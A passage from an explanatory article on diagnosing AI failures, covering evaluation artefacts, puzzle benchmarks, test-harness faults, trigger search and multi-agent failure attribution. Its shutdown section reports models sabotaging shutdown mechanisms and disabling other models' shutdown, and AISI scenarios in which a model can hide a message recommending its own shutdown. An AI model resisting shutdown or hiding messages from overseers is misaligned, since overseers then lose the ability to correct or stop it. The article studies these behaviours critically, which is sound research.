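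The 84 percent figure seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found all the versions "equally awful" at recognising primes. The results probably differ because the two tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which roughly 95 percent have such a factor and more than half are even. The March version could reject 16,450 because it ends in a zero, which takes some arithmetic knowledge but much less than testing 19,997 properly. So it could recognise easy composites but apparently not hard ones, and each test measured only one of these abilities.

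The June version of GPT-4 did not reliably recognise even the easy ones, since it gave the same answer to almost everything. But it had also stopped thinking step by step, as the prompt asked, and its average reply was 3.9 characters long, compared with 638 in March. When the researchers left out the request to reason, the March version scored only 59.6 percent, so much of the decline may come from the missing reasoning. The test shows that GPT-4 had stopped following an instruction, which mattered to anyone who relied on it, but it does not show how well the June version could have done with its reasoning written out.

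The code result also depends on what counts as a failure. The prompt asked for "the code only", and the output would have failed for a company whose software ran it directly. Chen and colleagues reasonably call this a problem, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the broader claim that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, fail to develop general problem-solving skills. As the test puzzles grew larger, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

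In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

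Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, with Claude Opus doing most of the writing. He had three main objections:

- From six pairs upwards, the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat held only three people. The models got zero for failing to do the impossible.
- Listing every move in a large Tower of Hanoi would exceed the models' output limits. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
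- When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, though he had run too few trials for a firm result.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the one about output limits is much weaker than it first appeared. In an early version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that the models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step, which would have exhausted 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models do not do this. At about ten tokens a move, one list for 8 disks takes some 2,600 tokens, and the limit matters only from about 13 disks. Lawsen corrected the mistake and argued instead that the models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use.

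Apple's researchers answered their critics in a later version of the paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. That is an odd description of the River Crossing puzzles, which had no solution. But the researchers also had good evidence that output length did not cause the failures. In Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the models typically made their first illegal move at about move 40 of 255, long before reaching any length limit. In River Crossing, the models failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

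A long answer also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each token right 99.99 percent of the time has less than a 37 percent chance of getting 10,000 tokens in a row right. But length alone does not seem to explain the Tower of Hanoi results. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5 percent per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves needed for 5 disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on 5 disks. Its error rate apparently rose with the size of the puzzle.

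Other researchers then reran the puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the need for one long answer. It still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks, because they often moved disks back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for each attempt and found that no answer reached that limit, so output limits were not the main cause of failure there either.

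River Crossing turned out very differently. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take 200 correct moves, too many to get right by luck. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat were much harder for it because few sequences of moves work. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for the three-pair puzzle that the models it tested failed. The three-pair failures Apple reported were real failures of those models, but not of reasoning models in general.

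The objections therefore weaken Apple's conclusion more than the Tower of Hanoi result itself. Early 2025 models did make mistakes when they had to carry out hundreds of moves in text, and Shojaee and colleagues found that giving them the method in the prompt did not help. But the same generation of models could write a correct program for 15 disks, and whether that counts as solving the puzzle depends on what the test is for. Apple's researchers wanted to study reasoning without tools, which is a legitimate aim, but their results are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a product that lets it run code.

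### Instructions to allow a shutdown

The third dispute concerns unwanted behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. According to its first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

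Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in Palisade's test to ambiguous instructions. The instructions asked the model to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but it couldn't do both, and they didn't say which took priority. After reading the model's reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they added that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The same clarification worked on o3 and o4-mini.

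Palisade responded by trying stricter instructions. In one, it told the model "YOU MUST allow yourself to be shut down", even with the task unfinished, and gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown more often, 97 percent of the time instead of 93, though a rise that small may be chance, depending on the number of runs. Palisade's researchers said that ambiguous instructions could not be the whole explanation. For Grok 4 they seem to be right, because otherwise the rate should have dropped sharply.

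Google DeepMind reported that o3 stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority, but Palisade reported that some resistance remained under its own strict wording. The two groups' wordings differed, and small differences can affect the results of this test. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules, than when it was in the user's message.

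Outside assessments have been cautious. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, reproduced the basic effect in o4-mini in about 15 percent of runs, with 100 runs for each wording, so the behaviour does not depend on something peculiar to Palisade's equipment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the results for 12 of the 13 models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance, and that clearer instructions weaken the finding further.

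Wording also affects the results of other tests. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance. The team added that companies' real prompts almost never contain such language. But Song, whose team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models disabling the shutdown of other models, told Fortune that her prompts had not stressed the goal's importance either.

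Ambiguity is a different kind of artefact from an unsolvable puzzle, because a model that disables a shutdown to finish some arithmetic has still disabled a shutdown. The clarified prompts are good evidence about the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they make a general drive to survive a poor explanation for that model's behaviour. They are less reassuring about deployment, where people will often give conflicting instructions without noticing.

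### Why repeating a faulty test confirms the wrong result

Several of these results held up when other people reran the same test, but that doesn't rule out a fault in the test itself. Suppose a model's true score is *t*, a fault in the test adds *b* to it, and chance adds a different amount *e* on each run. Averaging over many runs cancels out *e* but not *b*, so the error bars shrink around *t* + *b* instead of *t*.

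Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe a case in which a low score came from the test settings. An automated search for better prompts and settings for a small language model tuned on data about ageing found a change that raised the score, both on the first set of questions and on a second. A later audit showed that the original settings had allowed only 64 tokens for reasoning and answer together. When the auditors repeated the evaluation on 556 questions, the scorer could not read any of the answers the model gave under those settings. The change had raised the score by letting the model finish its answers.

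The audit also found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. Testing the model on new questions could not reveal this, because the software sent their answers too.

Xu and Chen put six faults from this episode into working test software, one at a time, to see whether a second set of questions would reveal them. Across four models, 20 combinations of fault and model gave a usable comparison. The same distortion clearly reappeared in nine, did not meet their criteria for reappearing in four, and the result was inconclusive in seven. Seven of those nine reappearances are weaker evidence, because the design of the experiment largely fixed the size of the distortion in advance.

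The other two, which are more informative, both involved a fault that changed the correct answers in the key. For Qwen3-14B, the fault altered about a fifth of the answers and lowered the score by 9.7 percentage points on the first set of questions and 9.0 on the second. A researcher who saw only those two lowered scores would have found them consistent and been less likely to suspect a fault.

The checks that exposed the original faults examined the test in a different way. Reading what the model actually received, or comparing each prompt's length with its expected length, can reveal extra text such as a leaked answer. Another check compares the model with a trivial strategy, such as always giving the same answer. On questions about whether a person had survived for ten years, Qwen3-14B scored about 84 percent with the two best prompts that the search found, but it answered "Yes" at least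 94 percent of the time, and always answering "Yes" would also have scored 84 percent. The same comparison would have exposed the problem with the 500 primes.

These checks can also raise false alarms. Xu and Chen ran them on seven versions of the software that had none of the six faults. One check on the inputs raised an alarm on all seven, and one of the comparisons with trivial strategies did so on three. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the prompts and answers, which researchers have to do anyway before deciding whether the test or the model is at fault.

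## How do researchers find which inputs trigger a failure?

After ruling out a faulty test, an investigator still has only one bad output, but the model's users need to know when to expect another. Suppose a classifier of household objects labels a photograph of a steel kettle on a lawn at dusk as a watering can. The cause could be the lawn, the dim light, the kettle itself, or something nobody has noticed, such as the angle of the spout.

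### Several versions of one photograph

The investigator can make pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. A deliberate change to one factor, with the rest held fixed, is an intervention. Here the investigator pastes the kettle onto a picture of a kitchen counter, then brightens the original photograph to look like midday, then puts a different kettle in the same place. The scores might come out like this:

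| Version | "Kettle" | "Watering can" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Kitchen counter instead of lawn | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Midday instead of dusk | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Red enamel kettle instead of steel | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Same kettle pasted onto another lawn | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Lawn with no kettle | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Of the three changes, only the new background corrects the label. The last two rows are checks. Pasting leaves faint edges around the kettle, which could affect the score by themselves, but the failure persists when the investigator pastes the kettle onto another lawn. "Watering can" still scores 0.55 when there is no kettle, so the grass probably accounts for much of the mistake.

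Changing one factor at a time can mislead if either of two factors is enough to cause the failure. If grass and dim light each had this effect, the model would still fail on a dim kitchen counter and on a bright lawn, and the investigator might wrongly rule out both factors. Testing all eight combinations of background, lighting and kettle would show that each can cause the failure. But the number of combinations doubles with each added two-way factor, so ten factors would require 1,024 versions.

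### New photographs

The investigator now suspects that the classifier tends to mistake kettles on grass for watering cans. This idea came from one photograph, so the investigator needs others to test it. Pictures from the internet would be a poor choice, because people who photograph kettles on grass are often camping, and camping kettles look different.

It is better to photograph each of 40 new kettles both on grass and on a table. Suppose the model fails on 14 kettles only on grass, one only on the table, two in both places and 23 in neither. The 25 kettles with the same result in both places don't indicate which surface causes more failures. If the surface didn't matter, each of the other 15 failures would be equally likely to occur on grass or on the table, and the chance of 14 or more occurring on grass would be 16/2<sup>15</sup>, or about 1 in 2,000.

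The flaw is therefore almost certainly real, but the description is incomplete, because the model correctly labeled 24 of the 40 kettles on grass. The investigator could look for what the other 16 have in common, and would then need more new photographs to test the answer.

### Test suites

Paired inputs can also reveal failures that nobody has reported. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, builds test suites for language software partly out of such pairs. The user lists abilities that the model should have, such as handling negation, and writes tests for each:

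- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. "The food was not good" should count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of the city in a restaurant review, and expects the same output.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "I hated the service" should not make a review count as more positive.

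Templates with blanks for the food, the city and the verb turn each test into hundreds of sentences, so researchers can measure a failure rate for each ability. The invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to know the right answer for the original sentence, so they also work where there is no complete test oracle. But they can only reveal failures somebody thought to test for. Humanity's First Exam uses families of variants to test the models of 2026 in a similar way.

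### Shrinking the input

If the failing input is a long prompt, the investigator may not know which factors to vary. Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, automatically removes parts of an input as long as the failure persists.

Suppose a prompt has eight lines and the failure occurs only when lines 3 and 6 are both present. The program first tries each half of the prompt, and neither triggers the failure. It then tries each pair of lines, and when no pair triggers the failure alone, it removes one pair at a time. The failure still occurs without lines 1 and 2, and then without lines 7 and 8, which leaves lines 3 to 6. Next the program removes single lines, and it can drop lines 4 and 5 but not 3 or 6. It stops when removing any remaining line would make the failure disappear. The result is not always the shortest failing prompt, because a different, smaller set of lines might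 also trigger the failure.

With a language model, each of these checks can take many runs. If the prompt fails 3 percent of the time, 20 checks of 99 runs each would take about 2,000 runs, and each check would still have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a failing version for a clean one. With ten failing versions, the chance of making that mistake at least once is 40 percent. It therefore helps to find a version of the prompt that fails more often before trying to shrink it.

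Reducing a photograph to the part that triggers the failure is harder. The program can grey out parts of the image, but an image that is mostly grey except for a kettle is unlike the training images, so the model may fail on it for a different reason than it failed on the original.

### Three lines in Grok's instructions

xAI removed parts of a prompt in a similar way in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update that had accidentally added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was using. The update was live for 16 hours.

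xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. In its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI singled out three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

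A chatbot with these instructions might respond to an extremist post with similar content. If so, the lines were only part of the trigger, and a test using polite posts could have missed the failure. xAI did not publish failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line was enough to cause the failure or all three were needed.

### Grouping thousands of errors

Slice discovery starts with a large set of test images, including many that the model got wrong, and looks for what the errors have in common. A slice is a describable subset of inputs on which the model does worse than it does overall. Programs that search for slices first convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then group the images into clusters.

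Clustering by appearance alone would mix the model's errors with its correct answers. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore also uses the correct label and the model's prediction. It assumes that each image comes from one of several hidden groups, and it adjusts the groups to maximise

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*(*j*) × *P*(*z<sub>i</sub>* | *j*) × *P*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *j*)<sup>*γ*</sup> × *P*(*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* | *j*)<sup>*γ*</sup>

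Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of image *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its correct label, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's prediction, and *j* is a group. If *γ* is zero, Domino groups images by appearance alone. A higher *γ* favours groups in which the model makes the same mistake, even if the images look less alike. For example, Domino might group images of kettles on lawns, in parks and beside tents, all of which the classifier labelled as watering cans. Someone then has to look at the images and decide whether the problem is grass, daylight or camping.

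In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people make this decision. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and used Domino and a similar program, PlaneSpot, to find slices in which it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly. Some groups were random samples of the model's errors, and the students did not know which.

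The researchers then looked for images that matched each description. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51 percent of those 136 were correct. The figure was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

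Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a slice. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. The three students who looked at each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza.

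These results support using Domino to get ideas, but about a quarter of its descriptions were wrong, so it would be a mistake to act on one without checking it. The researchers also checked the descriptions with images from the same collection that the programs had searched, which is a weaker test than using images from elsewhere.

### Slices that arise by chance

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs' search for errors misleads people. A program might collect the stop signs in snow that a model missed and leave out the ones the model detected, making snow look like a problem when it isn't.

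Even a program that included every image in a group would find some false patterns if it searched enough groups. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of images, whatever they show, and a program divides the images into 1,000 slices of 30, each with a plausible description. A slice contains three errors on average, but has a 2.6 percent chance of containing seven or more. About 26 slices will therefore have an error rate of at least 23 percent, and about two will reach 30 percent, although the model has no particular weakness. With real photographs, somebody could probably think of an explanation for each of these high error rates.

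Testing on new images exposes the false patterns, because a slice that did badly by luck will usually return to about three errors in 30. Testing all 26 suspicious slices this way would leave less than one false pattern on average, and using more new images would reduce this further. The new images must not be used to choose the slices or word the descriptions. Someone who revises a description after seeing the new results needs another set of images to test it.

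### Complaints as a source of ideas

Users can also supply the descriptions. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, with over 99 percent accuracy. They showed some of its mistakes to paid online workers and collected 163 short explanations of why it might have failed. Researchers could do the same with complaints from real users, but the complaints would need to identify the system and the output, as the reporting forms described earlier do.

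The explanations alone were weak evidence. The workers saw only failures, so even if several of them mentioned clear frames, the model might recognise most clear frames correctly. Or the people photographed in clear frames might all have worn them low on the nose, which could be the real cause. The researchers' software, Deblinder, therefore lets a developer test an idea by editing a photograph, for instance to darken the frames, or by running the model on new photographs.

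Ten machine learning practitioners tried it. Seven suspected that thin, clear or rimless glasses triggered the failure, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected something covering the eyes. Some were unsure how specific to be. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and a narrower description about hair covering the face, and another started with a broad idea and narrowed it when the tests did not support it.

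Cabrera and colleagues tested these ideas together by retraining the model with 673 extra photographs, many of them showing clear glasses or partly covered faces. At almost every training set size, this model did better than one trained with 644 extra photographs that did not target these weaknesses, though the advantage shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the practitioners had identified real gaps in the training data. But the researchers did not count how many of the ideas were correct, and because they added all the photographs together, the experiment cannot show which ones were.

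### Varying twelve factors at once

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied paired comparisons to language models on a much larger scale. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that people would disapprove of. In one of its 11 scenarios, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends shutting the model down.

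They varied 12 factors. Six could give a model a strategic reason to misbehave, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to behave well. These factors have about 7.4 million combinations, so the researchers drew a value for each factor at random on every run. Over 628,653 runs with 23 models, they could estimate the effect of each factor by fitting

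*P*(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*F*<sub>1</sub>) − … − *c*<sub>12</sub>(*F*<sub>12</sub>)))

In this formula, *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>12</sub> are the factors, each *c* is the estimated effect of one factor, and *b* sets the starting rate for a given model and scenario. The effects add up on a scale based on odds, so a factor that doubles the odds might raise a rate from 1 to 2 percent or from 33 to 50 percent. The formula has no terms for combinations of factors, so it would describe a case like the kettle poorly if either grass or dim light alone were enough to cause the failure.

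The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's goals, telling the model not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. The date and the amount of irrelevant text mattered much less. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything also had little effect. The researchers took this as some evidence against the idea that models misbehave mainly to bring about a particular result.

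The study also faced a version of the chance problem, because the models almost never misbehaved at first and the researchers changed the scenarios until the models did. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that earlier work had drawn criticism for deliberately searching for bad behaviour in this way.

If a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become less common even if the threat had no effect. This is because the researcher selected details that happened to work with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. This makes their comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the scenarios are still unusual, and some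 models' outputs mentioned that they were being tested.

Finding a trigger also does not establish a motive. In a scenario about buying computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models almost never disobeyed unless there was a conflict of goals. The transcripts showed that the models had often failed to send an urgent email because they were asking the user for clarification. The researchers thought this might well be innocent, though the pattern looks sinister without the transcripts.

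### Recurring mistakes in a model's output

Another approach is to describe what the bad outputs look like instead of what triggers them. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) presents PALLA, a program that does this. PALLA collects a model's outputs on a type of task, uses an automatic checker such as a compiler to separate good from bad, and groups the bad ones by error message. GPT-5.4-mini then writes short rules to recognise each group. PALLA keeps a rule only if it catches bad outputs and rejects almost no good ones.

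The mistakes were repetitive. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in the specialised language MLIR, it kept using operations that do not exist. A rule that looked for three invented names caught 35 percent of its errors. The three most active rules together caught 52 percent, and all 20 caught 74 percent. For TypeScript, the researchers learned the rules from 100 tasks and tested them on 50 others, which guards against patterns that arise by chance.

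Patterns found in one model often did not apply to another, so they need retesting when the model changes. In MLIR, rules from one model caught on average 69 percent of that model's errors but only 24 percent of other models' errors. One TypeScript rule rejected any answer that began with blank space. This worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B because such answers were almost always empty, but Gemma3-12B often put a blank line before a correct answer, so the rule would have rejected most of its correct answers.

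The method also needs many errors to learn from. 95 percent of Gemma3-12B's TypeScript answers compiled, which left only 25 that failed, and the resulting rules caught just 4 percent of the model's errors. The method would have the same problem with stronger models on most routine tasks.

### Which agent and which step?

When several AI agents work on a task together, each agent's input includes the others' output, and an early mistake may show up only much later. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether a language model could find the source of a failure. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have turned failure into success.

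The Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them. GPT-4o then searched for the errors by reading each log all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the responsible agent, at 53.5 percent. Reading step by step was the most accurate way to identify the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2 percent, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing.

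Results have improved considerably since. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which traces how information passes from step to step and looks for loops in which agents make no progress. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks newer models to identify the step. The table gives the share of exact steps that each method identified without being told the right answer to the task.

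| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46% | 39% |

Newer models with no special method do about as well as GPT-4o with EMFA, but the comparison is rough. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a sample of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the gap between the two newest models on long logs is a single log.

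Reported accuracy is much higher on artificial errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, report 91 percent accuracy on failures that researchers created by inserting a mistake, but 27 percent on 218 natural failures. The natural logs averaged 27 steps, against about six for the artificial ones, and there were far fewer of them to learn from, which probably explains part of the difference. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to recognise from the wording of each step, which RecordRoute mostly relies on. The 27 percent figure is a better guide to what a developer should expect.

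Two papers also question the labels themselves. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that each failure has one correct answer, and finds that models do well when the scoring accepts several reasonable answers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that researchers define the decisive step by what would happen if someone corrected it, but usually judge this by reading the log. For example, EMFA's final check has a language model estimate whether a correction would have worked, without running it.

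*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested proposed corrections by running them. Its agents handled refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. After a failure, another model chose one step and proposed a different action. The software restored the shop to its exact state before that step, made the change, and let the original agent continue five times. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway, the software also replayed the original action five times from the same point and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the new action.

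On 62 failures that agents made consistently, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. All 13 models failed to repair the same five failures. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing benchmarks. This rule worked poorly under replay, where forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17 points. A successful repair shows that the failure was still avoidable at that step, but the original mistake may have come earlier.

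## Why does a missing causal explanation make diagnosis hard?

Swapping the lawn for a kitchen counter corrected the label on the kettle photograph, while brightening the picture barely changed the scores. On the interventionist definition, this makes the lawn a cause of the failure. A factor *C* is a cause of a failure *F* if changing *C* alone changes the probability of *F*:

*P*(*F* | someone sets *C* to one value) ≠ *P*(*F* | someone sets *C* to another value)

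Observing that *C* and *F* occur together is weaker evidence, which is why internet photographs of camping kettles would not have settled the question.

This definition does not require knowing how the lawn affects the score inside the network, or why training made the model respond to lawns. An investigator usually needs to know both the cause in the input, which shows when the model will fail, and the cause in the training, which shows how to repair it.

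### What a known cause allows

Once the photo editor's developers found the line that read past the end of the image data, they knew which other files would crash the program, what to change and how to test the repair. Knowing that lawns cause the kettle mistake gives the classifier's developers some of the same information. They can predict that it will mislabel kettles in parks and on football pitches, and warn users. After a repair, they can test it on new photographs of kettles on grass and on tables to see whether it still makes more mistakes on grass. If they know only that the classifier mislabelled one photograph, all they can do is test that photograph again.

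Choosing the repair is harder, because several different faults in training could have produced the same mistake.

| Possible cause | How to test it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| People had labelled some kettles on lawns as watering cans | Correct the labels and retrain | Keep the corrected labels |
| Most watering cans in the training photographs stood on grass | Add kettles on grass and retrain | Collect more balanced photographs |
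| A new phone camera makes grass look unlike the training photographs | Photograph the same scene with an old phone | Train on pictures from the new phone |
| This training run happened to rely on grass | Retrain several times, changing only the random seed | Choose a version that recognises kettles on grass |

The second row describes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the model was not meant to use. Any of the four explanations could account for "watering can" getting a score of 0.64, and several could be true at once. The weights contain no record of which example or accident produced them.

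Three of these tests involve retraining the model, which an outsider investigating a hosted system cannot do. The developer can retrain it, but a model retrained on corrected labels may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the labels.

### Fifty models from one recipe

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and both depend on a seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

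Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns. If each infected person infects *β* others a day at the start and stays infectious for *D* days, early infections grow at a daily rate of about *β* − 1/*D*. Suppose that rate is 0.2. Then *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit the early data just as well as *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. But under the standard equations, about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and under 5 percent with the second. Someone who fits the model to the first few weeks of cases can't tell which pair is right.

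Training a neural network sets millions of parameters or more. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, and tested them on ordinary photographs and on badly degraded versions.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Very bright | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
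| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. The models' scores on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict which would do better on degraded ones. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, was much better on average, scoring 55.5 percent on pixelated photographs, but its accuracy still varied far more between seeds on degraded photographs than on ordinary ones.

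Two models trained with the same recipe would typically differ by nearly 3 points on pixelated photographs through chance alone, which makes a repair hard to check. If a developer corrected some labels, retrained once and gained 3 points, they would learn very little about whether the labels caused the failure. To find out, they would need to train several models with the old labels and several with the new.

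The same thing happened with models closer to practical use. The researchers trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the seed used in the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

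D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where the data lead every accurate model to the same flaw. For example, surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous, so a model that uses the ink will score better on such data than one that ignores it. Retraining the model several times may therefore help identify the cause. If every copy has the flaw, the data are probably responsible, and if only some do, chance in training is at least part of the cause.

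These models were small by today's standards. Training a leading language model dozens of times to see which failures persist would be extremely expensive, so this test is mostly impractical for the models people now complain about.

### The network that learned the weather

In the best-known story about a shortcut, an army wanted a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on the researchers' own pictures but no better than guessing on new ones. Then somebody noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

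In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen looked for the original experiment and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions he collected place it anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. In some versions the tank pictures are the sunny ones, and in others the network responds to shadows or to how the film was developed. Any citations lead only to fairly recent retellings, such as one that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992.

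The tank story probably began with a question from an audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk about a network that could detect tanks. He suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Kanal and Randall did work on finding tanks in aerial photographs at about that time. Branwen found no mention of a failure in their paper, and an earlier report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The Army classified the project's final reports, which may be why nobody corrected the story. Branwen thinks that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually came to state it as fact.

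Even as fiction, the tank story includes a poor diagnosis. The weather would be a plausible cause, but in most versions the investigation ends when somebody notices the difference in weather. Nobody photographs the same tank on a sunny day and a cloudy day to test whether the model's answer changes.

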